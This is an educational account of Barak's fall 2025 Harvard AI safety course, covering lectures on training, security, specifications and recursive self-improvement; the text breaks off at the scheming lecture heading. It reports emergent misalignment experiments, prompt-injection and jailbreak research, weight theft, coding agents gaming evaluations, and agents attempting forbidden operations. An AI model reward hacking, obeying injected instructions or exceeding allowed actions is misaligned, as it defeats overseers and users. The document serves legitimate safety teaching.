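# Harvard CS 2881R, Boaz Barak's AI safety course of fall 2025: lectures, readings and assessment

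## What the course was, who could take it and how a week ran

CS 2881R was a graduate course on AI safety and alignment that Boaz Barak taught at Harvard University in fall 2025. Alignment means getting an AI system to behave as intended. Barak is a theoretical computer scientist who also works part-time at OpenAI. Four teaching fellows (Harvard's name for teaching assistants) ran the course with him: Natalie Abreu, Sunny Qin, Hanlin Zhang and Roy Rinberg. Rinberg, the head fellow, later wrote about it in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*. The class met thirteen times between September 4 and December 4, on Thursdays from 3:45 to 6:30 pm, in Harvard's Science and Engineering Complex in Allston. A second edition followed in fall 2026, with mostly new speakers, according to Barak's lecture notes (2026).

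### What Barak wanted to teach

Barak set out his views in two essays earlier in 2025. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* he described alignment as "robust reasonable compliance", meaning that an AI system should follow a written specification exactly where it is clear, follow its spirit as ordinary people would understand it where it is not, and keep doing so even when an adversary supplies part of the input. He also argued that AI will not become safe on its own as it improves, and that detecting dangerous use matters more than refusing to help with it. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience* he wrote that researchers can solve the technical problem of alignment, but that obedient and honest AI would still leave the dangers of arms races, state surveillance and social upheaval. He worried less about total failure than about partial success, in which developers align a system well enough to release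 it and discover the harmful exceptions too late.

Barak announced the course in July 2025 in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, where he named two themes, measurement and scale. He observed that once AI researchers can measure an objective, they can usually improve on it. Safety is harder to measure because it often concerns worst-case behavior, the interaction of many people and programs, or conduct that is difficult to define, such as cheating. One example is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Researchers must decide which behavior counts as reward hacking before they can tell whether a new training method reduces it, and Barak included this problem of definition in his list of questions for the course.

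The course considered scale because AI systems keep growing in the data and computing power they use, in what they can do and in how widely people deploy them. Barak therefore wanted to ask whether each danger and each remedy gets better or worse as systems grow. A simple example from his list is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it has learned in training, which a thief needs to run a copy. The more capable the model, the more its weights are worth stealing and the better the developer has to guard them.

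Before settling the content, Barak asked readers of LessWrong, an online forum with many readers interested in AI safety, what he should teach. In *Call for suggestions*, posted on July 3, he said he intended 80% of the course to be technical and hoped to borrow lessons from fields such as aviation safety, drug safety and nuclear arms control. An employee of Redwood Research, a group that works on controlling AI systems that may act against their developers, wanted a good part of the course to cover scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Barak answered that he wanted to discuss the more general question of the gap between training, evaluation and deployment, since a model might be able to tell which of these it is in and act differently in each.

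Another reader proposed teaching "barriers", arguments that rule out whole families of solutions. For example, if humanity gets only one attempt at making a safe superhuman AI, no method that depends on first watching how such an AI behaves can work. A further reply recommended agent foundations, a mathematical approach to idealized reasoners, and especially the problem of how a weak agent can check the actions of a stronger one. Barak acknowledged that this problem is close to his own research in computational complexity, but he turned the suggestion down, writing, "I plan to keep the course very empirical."

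One reader suggested *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, and a paper by METR, which tests what AI systems can do, on the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Barak assigned both for the first lecture, as he mentioned in *boazbarak's Shortform*. By late September, in *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, he was calling the course a "tasting menu" and wondering whether the lectures had become too philosophical, although the experiments and projects remained technical.

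### Prerequisites

Harvard students could apply, as could MIT students through an agreement between the two universities. On the course website, Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), Barak asked for mathematical maturity and for proficiency with proofs, probability and information theory. He also expected applicants to have taken an undergraduate machine learning course or the equivalent. He expected them, for instance, to know the difference between empirical loss (a model's error on its training examples) and population loss (its expected error on the whole population those examples come from), and to understand gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments by which a neural network learns. They also needed to be comfortable in Python and able to train a basic neural network.

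After the course, students described the necessary preparation in more practical terms. Fifteen answered a question about it in Harvard's course evaluation (2025), and nearly all named some mix of programming, machine learning, research experience and the ability to read papers. Nobody mentioned proofs or information theory. One student thought mathematical ability was necessary to truly understand the readings, but another wrote that the course "doesn't use any real math". A fourth-year undergraduate told future students that some Python was enough, because the course encouraged the use of AI. However, all fifteen had passed an entrance exercise in which they trained a model, so they may have underrated skills they all shared.

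### Homework Zero

Barak capped the class to keep discussion workable and because computing power was limited. Applicants had to submit an entrance exercise, Homework Zero, by August 4, a month before the first lecture. It asked them to replicate a recent finding about language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Developers often fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

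Three students, Jay Chooi, Natalia Siwek and Atticus Wang, explained the two papers behind the exercise in *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction* (2025). Both papers study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples also behaves badly on unrelated matters. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on insecure computer code, and the models then did things such as endorsing the enslavement of humans by AI. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with other kinds of harmful examples, such as risky financial advice. They worked with "model organisms", small models made misaligned on purpose so that researchers can study them, as biologists study fruit flies. The smallest had half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

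Turner and colleagues also needed very little training to do it. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a model's original weight matrix *W* unchanged and learns only a correction, *BA*, that is added to it. *B* has *r* columns and *A* has *r* rows, so a small rank *r* leaves few numbers to learn. The effect appeared even at *r* = 1, where each correction is a single column multiplied by a single row. Training such a small correction to a small model takes little computing power, which made the experiment feasible for applicants working at home.

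The exercise ran in these steps:

1. The applicant filled in an interest form and received an invitation to a repository with code and instructions.
2. Following Turner and colleagues, the applicant fine-tuned a small model on harmful examples from a narrow field.
3. The applicant then put questions from other fields to the model and checked whether the bad behavior had spread. Turner and colleagues had a second language model score each answer for alignment and, separately, for coherence. The second score matters because clumsy fine-tuning can leave a model babbling, and a nonsensical answer is no evidence of bad intent.
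4. The applicant submitted the work, and could claim back up to $40 spent on computing.

Barak later put the assignment online, and by September 10 he had pointed readers of his blog to it in *CS 2881* (2025). *Emergent Misalignment Model (Harvard CS 2881 HW0)*, uploaded under the name bigsnarfdude, illustrates the kind of result the assignment gives. The uploader, who may not have been a student in the course, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on 7,049 examples of bad medical advice. Asked about investing, the model replied that diversification was optional and professional advice unnecessary. A few selected answers like this show that bad advice can spread from medicine to other subjects, but they don't measure how often it does.

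A total of 274 people submitted interest forms. According to Rinberg's *Reflections*, the staff selected among applicants by their Homework Zero score, interest in the subject and background. *Reflections* puts the class at about 70 students, while Harvard's evaluation lists 65 enrolled. About half were experienced undergraduates, and the rest were graduate students, perhaps a fifth of them working toward a PhD. Barak noted scientists, engineers and law students among them.

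### A week of the course

Each week's work began on Perusall, a platform where a class reads the same texts and discusses them in written comments. Barak read the comments to see what students thought was confusing or wrong, and used them to prepare lectures. He reported in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* that many students wrote substantive comments, though some did not.

On Thursdays Barak lectured and led a discussion, or an outside researcher led part or all of the session. Guests who could not travel spoke by video. Nicholas Carlini and Keri Warr of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, were the first, on September 18. Barak had feared that a video session would be dull, but it stayed lively because the students were all in one room and he could carry the microphone to anyone with a question.

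Most sessions also included the weekly experiment, a small, ungraded study on the subject of the lecture. About four volunteers prepared it beforehand and presented it in about 15 minutes. Barak encouraged them to show their dead ends too, which he thought could be more useful to researchers than a polished result.

Valerio Pepe presented the first experiment on September 4. Homework Zero had dealt with how bad examples from one field can make a model worse in others, and Pepe tested whether good examples from one field can make it better in others. He had a small Llama model answer 6,000 bioethics questions under an instruction to apply four principles of medical ethics, then fine-tuned the model on its own answers with the instruction removed. Chooi and colleagues report that the model's alignment score on questions about environmental policy rose from 77.6 to 82.4. That gain is hard to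 interpret because, in a second test, fine-tuning the model on its ordinary answers to 6,000 general prompts, which were not intended to have ethical content, also raised its alignment score, from 76.6 to 87.85. The two tests used different questions and judges, so the sizes of the gains are not comparable. But the bioethics answers also came from the model itself, so the first gain may owe more to training on its own answers than to bioethics.

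The timetable sometimes slipped. On September 25 the students wrote their own model specifications, which are documents that state how a model should behave. The exercise ran so long that Barak postponed that day's experiment by a week and planned to move his material on catastrophic risks to October 16.

After class, students wrote up lectures and experiments for LessWrong, and Barak posted videos on YouTube. The videos were recorded by a fixed camera in the room, so they can miss the whiteboard and parts of the discussion. Outside speakers could ask not to appear. The written record is less complete. LessWrong's *CS 2881r* (2025), which collects the posts, has notes on the lectures from weeks 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, and mainly accounts of experiments for the later weeks.

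Students had to attend every lecture and do the reading beforehand. They could use laptops, but Barak asked those who did to sit at the back so their screens would not distract others. He encouraged students to use generative AI as much as they could for studying, assignments and projects, and to try models from several companies. In return, he expected more ambitious projects than in past years.

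### The lectures

The schedule on Harvard's course website lists ten outside speakers, including four from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, on five dates. It is probably incomplete. In late September Barak named Joel Becker of METR among his confirmed speakers, and a student recalled guests from METR in Harvard's evaluation, but the schedule does not list Becker and the date of any such talk is uncertain. Another student praised "the economists' presentations", but the schedule lists only one economist, Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist.

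| Date (2025) | Lecture | Outside speakers on the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| September 4 | Introduction | None |
| September 11 | Modern LLM Training | None |
| September 18 | Adversarial Robustness, Jailbreaks, Prompt Injection, Security | Nicholas Carlini and Keri Warr (Anthropic) |
| September 25 | Model Specifications & Compliance | None |
| October 2 | Content Policies | Ziad Reslan (OpenAI) |
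| October 9 | Recursive Self-Improvement | None |
| October 16 | Capabilities vs. Safety | None |
| October 23 | Scheming, Reward Hacking & Deception | Buck Shlegeris (Redwood Research), Marius Hobbhahn (Apollo Research) |
| October 30 | Economic Impacts of Foundation Models | Ronnie Chatterji (OpenAI) |
| November 6 | Interpretability | Neel Nanda (Google DeepMind), Bowen Baker and Leo Gao (OpenAI), Jack Lindsey (Anthropic) |
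| November 13 | Emotional Reliance and Persuasion | None |
| November 20 | Military & Surveillance Applications of AI | None |
| December 4 | AI 2035: Possible Futures of AI | None |

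## Lectures 1 to 5: forecasts, training methods, security and rules for models

### Lecture 1: forecasts and definitions (September 4)

For the first lecture, Barak assigned two opposed views of AI's future. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. They argued that institutions adopt AI slowly however fast it develops, especially in fields such as medicine where mistakes are dangerous. They also doubted that test scores show much about usefulness, since a model that does well on the bar exam may still be a poor lawyer. They wanted regulation and a society better able to absorb shocks, and warned that restricting who may have powerful AI could make the world more fragile.

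*AI 2027* describes superhuman AI arriving within about five years, during an arms race between the United States and China. It predicts that AI systems will speed up the research that produces better AI systems, which no earlier technology could do. Chooi and colleagues recorded the class's objections, including that society never adopts a technology so quickly. Wang replied that the scenario doesn't need wide adoption, because competing companies could use their best systems inside their own laboratories. Another student asked why the scenario did not put limits on chip exports first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a coauthor, answered that the US would squander even a two-year lead, partly by letting China steal the model weights.

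The third reading was METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025). They introduced the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. They timed people on tasks that ranged from a few seconds of programming to about eight hours of machine learning work, and gave the same tasks to models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. Students objected that human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because some long, tedious jobs take little skill.

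Horizons have since grown faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months on largely software tasks. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, they found horizons of up to 27 hours among public models. If the seven-month trend had continued from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the longest horizon would have been six or seven hours. The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that different treatments of the human timings changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in the timings could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

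The new figures have not settled the dispute between the two readings. METR also tested models on work that requires judgment, and its staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on real work inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. On the other side, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cited METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. He put this several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline.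 These findings are compatible because a laboratory can work much faster with models that still need people to choose and judge the work.

In the lecture, Barak distinguished two ways to define artificial general intelligence (AGI). A definition by capability might require that AI systems can do 90% of the remote work that takes a very good worker a week, while one by impact might require that they have replaced half of today's remote jobs. Many years can separate the two milestones. The first mass-produced electric car, for example, appeared in 1996, but it took about another 20 years for many people to drive one. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is largely about this delay. However, Barak pointed out that once AI can do a task, the price of having it done falls very quickly, so people and AI systems are unlikely to compete at similar cost for long.

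He then compared three ways of specifying what an aligned system should do. A developer can give it a few abstract principles (like Asimov's laws of robotics), train it to have good character traits, or write a detailed model specification. As Chooi and colleagues summarize the lecture, the evidence so far suggests that more capable models are easier to align because they understand instructions and intentions better, but their failures could also be more catastrophic. Barak listed possible failures ranging from ordinary hacking and misuse, through job loss and surveillance, to scheming.

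In that day's experiment, by Valerio Pepe, training a small model on bioethics improved its alignment score on environmental policy. Pepe (2025), in *Some Generalizations of Emergent Misalignment*, names OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much larger model, as the judge that gave the scores. According to the class notes, the judge was another copy of the same one-billion-parameter Llama model, but Pepe's account is more direct. Scores from such a copy would be weak evidence, because so small a model may struggle to follow an argument and may score tone or length instead, and it would probably share the tested model's blind spots.

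Pepe again says GPT-4o wrote the bioethics answers, while the notes attribute them to the small Llama. If he is right, the gain did not come from training the model on its own answers, contrary to what the notes suggest. But GPT-4o would then have written the training answers, written the 50 test questions and graded the results, so the fine-tuned model may have scored better partly because it sounded more like its judge. Pepe's error margins do not address this. He calculated them by having GPT-4o grade each answer ten times, which measures how consistent the judge is but not whether another 50 questions would give the same result.

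In one example, the models were asked whether to enforce fishing quotas that deprive communities of their livelihood. The original model listed arguments on both sides without deciding, and scored 75. The fine-tuned model gave an opinion and scored 85. Some of the measured gain in alignment may therefore reflect a greater tendency to answer the question.

### Lecture 2: how developers train a model (September 11)

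The second lecture covered how developers make modern language models. The required reading included papers on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, and on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reasons in writing before it answers. According to Chen (2025) in *Modern LLM Training*, Barak's main point was that the successful methods are simple and keep improving with more data and computing power, even if they use neither efficiently.

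Training has three stages, all of which adjust the model's weights to make some pieces of text more likely and others less:

1. **Pretraining.** The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in huge amounts of text from the internet. Any existing text will do, because the next word is always there to check the prediction against.
2. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The developer supplies prompts with model answers, and trains the model to give those answers. This turns a text predictor into a chatbot that follows instructions.
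3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model writes its own answers, and each answer receives a score, called a reward. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward can come from people, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where they usually compare several answers and say which they prefer. Because their time is expensive, developers often train a second model to predict these preferences and use it to score many more answers. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the final answer instead, which allows training on a much larger scale.

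Barak worked through the mathematics of the third stage, known as the policy gradient. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the model gives answer *y*, and *r*(*y*) the reward for it. The average reward is the sum, over all possible answers, of *p*(*y*) times *r*(*y*). The developer wants its gradient, meaning the direction in which to change the weights so that the average reward rises fastest. The rewards are fixed, so only the probabilities change:

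∇E[*r*] = Σ *r*(*y*) ∇*p*(*y*)

Nobody can add up this sum over every possible text. But calculus gives ∇*p* = *p* ∇log *p*, and substituting it turns the sum back into an average over the model's own answers:

∇E[*r*] = Σ *p*(*y*) *r*(*y*) ∇log *p*(*y*) = E[*r* ∇log *p*]

The developer can estimate the gradient by sampling answers, scoring them, and multiplying each score by the gradient of that answer's log probability.

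Suppose a model can give only two answers, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and has a single adjustable number θ. The probability of A is sigmoid(θ) = 1/(1 + e^−θ), which starts at 0.2. The gradient of log *p* is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for A and −0.2 for B. The model answers A 20% of the time, so A contributes 0.2 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.16 to the expected gradient. B contributes nothing because its reward is 0. Adding 0.16 to θ raises the probability of A from 20% to about 22.7%. If both answers earned a reward of 1, their contributions would be 0.2 × 0.8 and 0.8 × −0.2, which cancel, so on average the model would learn nothing.

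This formula uses only the reward, so training reinforces a program that passes its tests by cheating as much as one that passes honestly. This makes reward hacking hard to avoid.

Reinforcement learning also produced reasoning models. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can only think longer about a hard problem by writing more. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers to mathematics problems. Its scores rose sharply, but its written reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read. DeepSeek trained the final R1 with several rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make its reasoning more readable.

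Developers use the same tools for safety, at first mostly to train models to refuse harmful requests. Deliberative alignment, which Barak presented as a newer approach, trains a model to reason about a written safety specification before it answers. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of applying the specification in different situations, then use reinforcement learning to reward answers that apply it well. The aim is a model that can work out which part of a request is safe to help with. Its written reasoning may also reveal an intention to misbehave, though training against that evidence can teach a model to hide that intention.

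For the weekly experiment, three students, Ahani, Huang and Wang, tried to find the best opening instruction for a chatbot in *Optimizing Prompts with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The course website had suggested applying the policy gradient to 10,000 names of notable people to learn which "You are X" instruction gives the best results. The students used a simpler method, a multi-armed bandit, which tries instructions from a fixed list, records their rewards, and gradually favors the ones that do well while still testing those it has rarely tried.

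The students ran three trials. In the first, the model solved school-level mathematics problems whether it answered as Alan Turing or as Beyoncé, so the character made no real difference. Next they told GPT-4o to use only what its character would know, and asked specialist questions. Albert Einstein answered most of them, including those on music. The bandit learned to avoid Mozart on the music questions because he reminisced about his life, which lowered his reward. In the third trial, on common misconceptions and on people's preferences between answers, rewards did not rise during training, though some of the chosen character descriptions improved scores on separate questions about misconceptions. The students concluded that their setup was not sensitive enough, because each turn used a different random question and the differences between questions hid any effect of the instruction.

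### Lecture 3: attacks and security (September 18)

Barak's part of the third lecture applied the history of computer security to AI. The first lesson was not to rely on secrecy. Makers of DVDs, luggage locks and voting machines hoped that attackers would not learn how their systems worked, but attackers found out. According to Cakar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness, Jailbreaks, Prompt Injection, Security*, Barak said that many people in AI have not yet learned this lesson.

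Barak also warned against dismissing attacks that look merely theoretical, since attackers may be able to do more than the best attack known so far. Researchers found the first weakness in MD5, a method for producing digital fingerprints of files, in 1993, two years after its design. By 2004 they could make two files with the same fingerprint in an hour on a cluster of computers, and by 2006 in a minute on a laptop. People kept using MD5, and in 2012 researchers discovered that the Flame malware had exploited it to forge a Microsoft certificate.

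Defense in depth means using several independent layers of protection, so that one failure does not give an attacker everything. Barak added that designers should build security in from the start. Programmers spent decades patching buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold, before languages that prevent the error offered a more fundamental solution. He feared that prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, would become "the buffer overflow of the 2020's".

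One structural defense against prompt injection is to use separate models for reading and acting. The model that reads an untrusted document cannot send money or data, and the model that can do so never sees the document. The first model may still follow an injected instruction, but it can do much less harm.

Nicholas Carlini then described attacks he and his colleagues had developed against chatbots, including jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model ignore its safety training. They found by accident that a simple, repetitive request made ChatGPT output memorized training data at 150 times its usual rate. The attack worked hundreds of times less often on other models, and they could not explain why. Carlini said a researcher can usually understand a puzzling flaw in ordinary software after a week's work. Barak added that in machine learning it is dangerously easy to invent a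 convincing explanation that fails on the next model.

This ignorance also makes attacks hard to rule out. OpenAI could block the repetitive request, but the model still held the memorized data, and another request might extract it. A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is secure. In one of the assigned papers, Carlini and his colleagues showed that existing automated attacks on text often failed where brute-force search could find a successful input. Attacks can also transfer between models. Some that the researchers developed on a small public model worked on larger private ones between 20% and 80% of the time.

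Carlini was most hopeful about guarantees that do not require anyone to understand the model, such as differential privacy, a way of training that provably limits how much any one training example can affect the weights. It is slower and makes models less useful, so developers had not applied it in this form at scale. In practice they used classifiers, separate models that check both the user's messages and the answers for harmful content. When a couple of thousand people tried to break one such system, only a few got past it on all of the most dangerous questions. Carlini called this a patch, though one that works. He joked that people in machine learning call a system secure if the attack fails half the time, whereas cryptographers count a system as broken if an attack takes half as many steps as it should, even if it would still take until the end of the universe.

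The last subject was protecting model weights. A RAND Corporation report, also assigned, lists about 38 ways to steal them and defines five levels of security, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. Some weights can also be recovered from a model's ordinary outputs. Carlini's group reconstructed the final layer of an OpenAI model this way, and OpenAI confirmed the result.

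The class also discussed security inside AI companies under the Chatham House Rule, which lets listeners repeat what someone said but not who said it. Defenders should assume that a state will get in, and should make theft slow and noticeable. Weights are very large files, so a company can slow their theft by limiting how much data leaves its network. At one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days to copy. The limit applies to all data because a thief could disguise the weights to get past a filter that looks for them.

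Ely Hahami, Emira Ibrahimović and Lavik Jain presented the experiment. They told a model to answer a factual question and ignore a marked passage, which contained an instruction to give a fixed number instead. They used a bandit algorithm like the previous week's to search 700 such passages for the most effective ones against a small OpenAI model. The students then tested those passages on o3-mini, a reasoning model, at low and then high reasoning effort, using 1,000 questions from each of three collections.

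They reported that more reasoning made the model more robust. For example, when asked about an Argentine labor minister, it gave the planted number at low reasoning effort and a person's name at high effort. According to Cakar, however, more reasoning reduced successful attacks less than the students had hoped, and less than an earlier paper by Barak had suggested. Both accounts can be right if the improvement was modest, but one example is not enough to measure it.

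### Lecture 4: model specifications (September 25)

Before the fourth lecture, students read OpenAI's Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* (2025) divides the Spec into a five-level chain of command, rules for safety and rules for performance. The chain of command settles conflicts between instructions by ranking OpenAI's rules above those of a business that builds a product on the model, and the business's instructions above the user's. Cakar linked the Spec to the previous week's lesson about secrecy, because OpenAI also keeps a private version of the document, partly so that users cannot argue with its reasoning.

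In class, groups of students wrote their own specifications. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, Barak called the discussion fascinating and thought some of it might influence his ideas for future changes to OpenAI's document.

Models don't always follow their specification. OpenAI later reported on its alignment blog that GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec 72% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 89%, but the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. OpenAI tested its own models against its own rules, so the results are better evidence of progress within the company than of whether the rules are good.

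### Lecture 5: content policies (October 2)

Online platforms wrote rules about harmful content long before chatbots existed, and the fifth lecture considered what AI companies can learn from them. *Content Policies* (Yang and Crosier Samuel, 2025) describes three readings. Mike Masnick's 2022 essay for Techdirt follows an imaginary platform that promises free speech, then adds one rule after another as it encounters child abuse images, copyright claims, hate speech and foreign laws. Casey Newton's 2019 report in The Verge describes contract workers who moderated Facebook for $28,800 a year and developed trauma, anxiety and sometimes a belief in the conspiracy theories they reviewed. A 2024 article in Wired covers Google's Gemini, which produced historically inaccurate images, apparently because Google overcorrected for a lack of diversity.

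The speaker, Ziad Reslan, worked on product policy at OpenAI. He said platforms alternate between allowing too much harm and silencing too many people. As a compromise, people usually write the policy, automated systems look for violations, and human moderators decide the difficult cases. AI can review some of the most disturbing content in place of moderators, and it can apply a long policy more consistently than a person who has to remember it.

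Reslan gave the class a real case in which Facebook had removed a picture of the Nazi propagandist Joseph Goebbels with a quotation, under a rule against praising or supporting dangerous people. Users appealed, arguing that the post was a warning about false information. A slight majority of the students favored leaving the post up. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews such decisions, had reached the same conclusion.

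A chatbot does not fit the rules for either a social network or a private document. Nobody expects Google Docs to stop them from typing something offensive. A conversation with a chatbot feels just as private, but the company's system helps write the content, and the user may publish it. Images are harder still because they come without an explanation. If a user asks for the best fruit, a chatbot can discuss several in text, but a picture of a banana gives only one answer. A portrait of Donald Trump can be neutral if the user asked for Trump, but political if the user asked for the best president.

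The class voted on whether to allow various images, including a Renaissance-style beheading and a plane hitting the Eiffel Tower, then tried to write rules that matched its votes. All the policies had loopholes. Reslan told them, "Wherever you draw the line you create edge cases," though he thought companies still had to draw one.

Hugh Van Deventer then presented the experiment left over from the previous week, which tested whether a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation, can replace safety training. He compared two versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, each with about eight billion parameters. One had little safety training and the other, RealSafe, had a lot. He wrote a minimal prompt of a few sentences, a list of eight principles and a list of about 30 rules, then tested all eight combinations, including no prompt.

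Each test had 500 questions: 200 harmful requests, 200 harmless ones that sound suspicious, and 100 general knowledge and reasoning problems to check whether the prompts made the models less capable. Van Deventer ran each test three times with fresh samples. With a suitable prompt, the model with less safety training came within 5% of RealSafe's refusal rate on harmful requests, and wrongly refused a tenth to half as many harmless ones. RealSafe refused 98% to 100% of the hardest harmless questions.

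Van Deventer concluded, with reservations, that prompting might work better than this particular safety training, but Yang and Crosier Samuel concluded from his presentation that training matters far more than prompts. The disagreement depends partly on what counts as safe. RealSafe does better if the only aim is to refuse harmful requests, but a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on that measure.

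On either reading, some of the difference in refusals may also come from the base models, because one version was built on Alibaba's Qwen3 and the other on Meta's Llama 3.1. To separate the effects, Van Deventer would have needed two copies of one model that differed only in their safety training, and he could not find a ready-made pair.

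## Lectures 6 to 13: self-improving AI, scheming, interpretability and effects on society

### Lecture 6: recursive self-improvement (October 9)

The sixth lecture covered recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The question was whether this would only sustain AI progress or accelerate it. Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might surpass people, wrote one of the four required readings on Harvard's schedule and co-wrote another with two others. These two readings describe three feedback loops, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips, or builds more chips. The software loop could be the fastest because it needs no new factories.

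The argument about software depends on a single number, *r*. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *R* the total research effort so far, and suppose that *A* = *R*^*r*. Each doubling of research effort then doubles software quality *r* times. Once AI does the research, better software also means faster research:

d*R*/d*t* = *A* = *R*^*r*

The growth rate of *A* is *r* times the growth rate of *R*, which comes to *r* × *R*^(*r*−1). Since *R* = *A*^(1/*r*), each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^((*r*−1)/*r*), and so multiplies the next doubling time by 2^((1−*r*)/*r*).

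With *r* = 2, that factor is 0.71. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes eight and a half months and the third takes six. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would fit into 3.4 years, so in practice some physical limit would stop the process first. With *r* = 0.5, the factor is 2, and the doublings take one year, two years, four years and so on. With *r* = 1, every doubling takes a year. Doublings therefore speed up only if AI gets better at research faster than new ideas get harder to find.

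A common objection is that research also takes computing power and experiments, which may not speed up just because the researchers do. In their notes on the lecture, Qin, Khan and Liu (2025), in *CS 2881r Week 6 Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a model that includes computing power, *C*, alongside intelligence, *I*:

d*I*/d*t* ∝ *I*^α *C*^(1−α)  and  d*C*/d*t* ∝ *I*^*c*

*c* describes how strongly greater intelligence speeds up the growth of computing power. If *c* is below 1, growth is only polynomial and self-improvement "fizzles". If *c* equals 1, growth is exponential, and above 1 intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date. If computing power stayed fixed, the first equation would give polynomial growth for any α below 1, so in this model, unlike in Davidson's, better software alone can never cause an explosion. The models differ in how far good ideas can make up for a shortage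 of chips.

Barak explained another limit in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025), an essay he published a few weeks after the lecture. He used a simplified version of a model by the economist Benjamin Jones. Suppose AI cannot do a fraction ρ of research tasks, and does the others λ times as productively as people. Total productivity then rises by a factor of

1 / (ρ + (1−ρ)/λ)

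If ρ is 0.1, even infinitely fast AI makes research only ten times as productive, because people still have to do the remaining tenth. The scenario *AI 2027*, which the class discussed again, has a similar limit. In its account of September 2027, thousands of copies of a superhuman AI researcher speed up research only about 50 times because they run short of computing power.

Data from 2026 fit the idea of bottlenecks. According to *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its programming tool, and code output per person has risen eightfold. METR, however, estimates that progress at Anthropic has only about doubled in speed. Jones's formula gives the same doubling if 57% of the work becomes eight times as productive. This is only an illustration, because the amount of code is a crude measure of productivity.

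The experiment tested whether several AI agents working together can do research tasks that one cannot. Four students arranged agents in a branching tree, in which each delegates to others below it, or in a star around one coordinator. On a task of classifying medical data, the tree reached an accuracy of 0.916, the star 0.890 and a single agent 0.854. But the groups made seven calls to the language model and the single agent made only one, so the gain may come from the extra computation. All the arrangements did worse than expected when exploring a dataset without a precise goal, and many agents attempted operations that the students had forbidden.

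Qin and colleagues thought the readings were more useful for reasoning about possible futures than for predicting dates, because small errors multiply when a forecast rests on many assumptions. In his essay, Barak likewise wrote that nobody yet knew whether automating AI research would cause an explosion, a lasting increase in speed, a one-time boost or a continuation of the existing trend.

### Lecture 7: capabilities and safety (October 16)

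The schedule gives only a title for the seventh lecture, "Capabilities vs. Safety", and the students posted no notes on it. Barak had planned to move his material on responsible scaling and catastrophic risks to this session.

A responsible scaling policy is a company's promise to strengthen its safeguards as its models become more dangerous. The company decides in advance which capabilities would be dangerous and what it must do if a model reaches them. For example, it might promise not to release a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon until it has much better protection against misuse and theft. Each company has its own name for these documents, so Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, calls them frontier safety policies. Painter is policy director at METR, which came up with the idea.

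Such policies would matter less if models became safe enough on their own as they improved. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Barak wrote that more capable models are also better aligned by several measures, including how well they follow their specifications, but that the improvement is too small given the higher stakes. If a new model fails half as often as the old one, but people use it for work where a failure does ten times the damage, the expected damage is five times as high. Barak listed dishonesty, reward hacking and vulnerability to attack among the problems researchers have not fully solved.

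More capable models can be more prone to reward hacking. *Chasing the Public Score* (2026) describes tests in which coding agents exploited the evaluation in 403 runs, and stronger models did so more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77. This is compatible with Barak's view of the overall trend, because a model can follow ordinary instructions better than its predecessor and also be better at finding flaws in a test.

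### Lecture 8: scheming and reward hacking (October 23)

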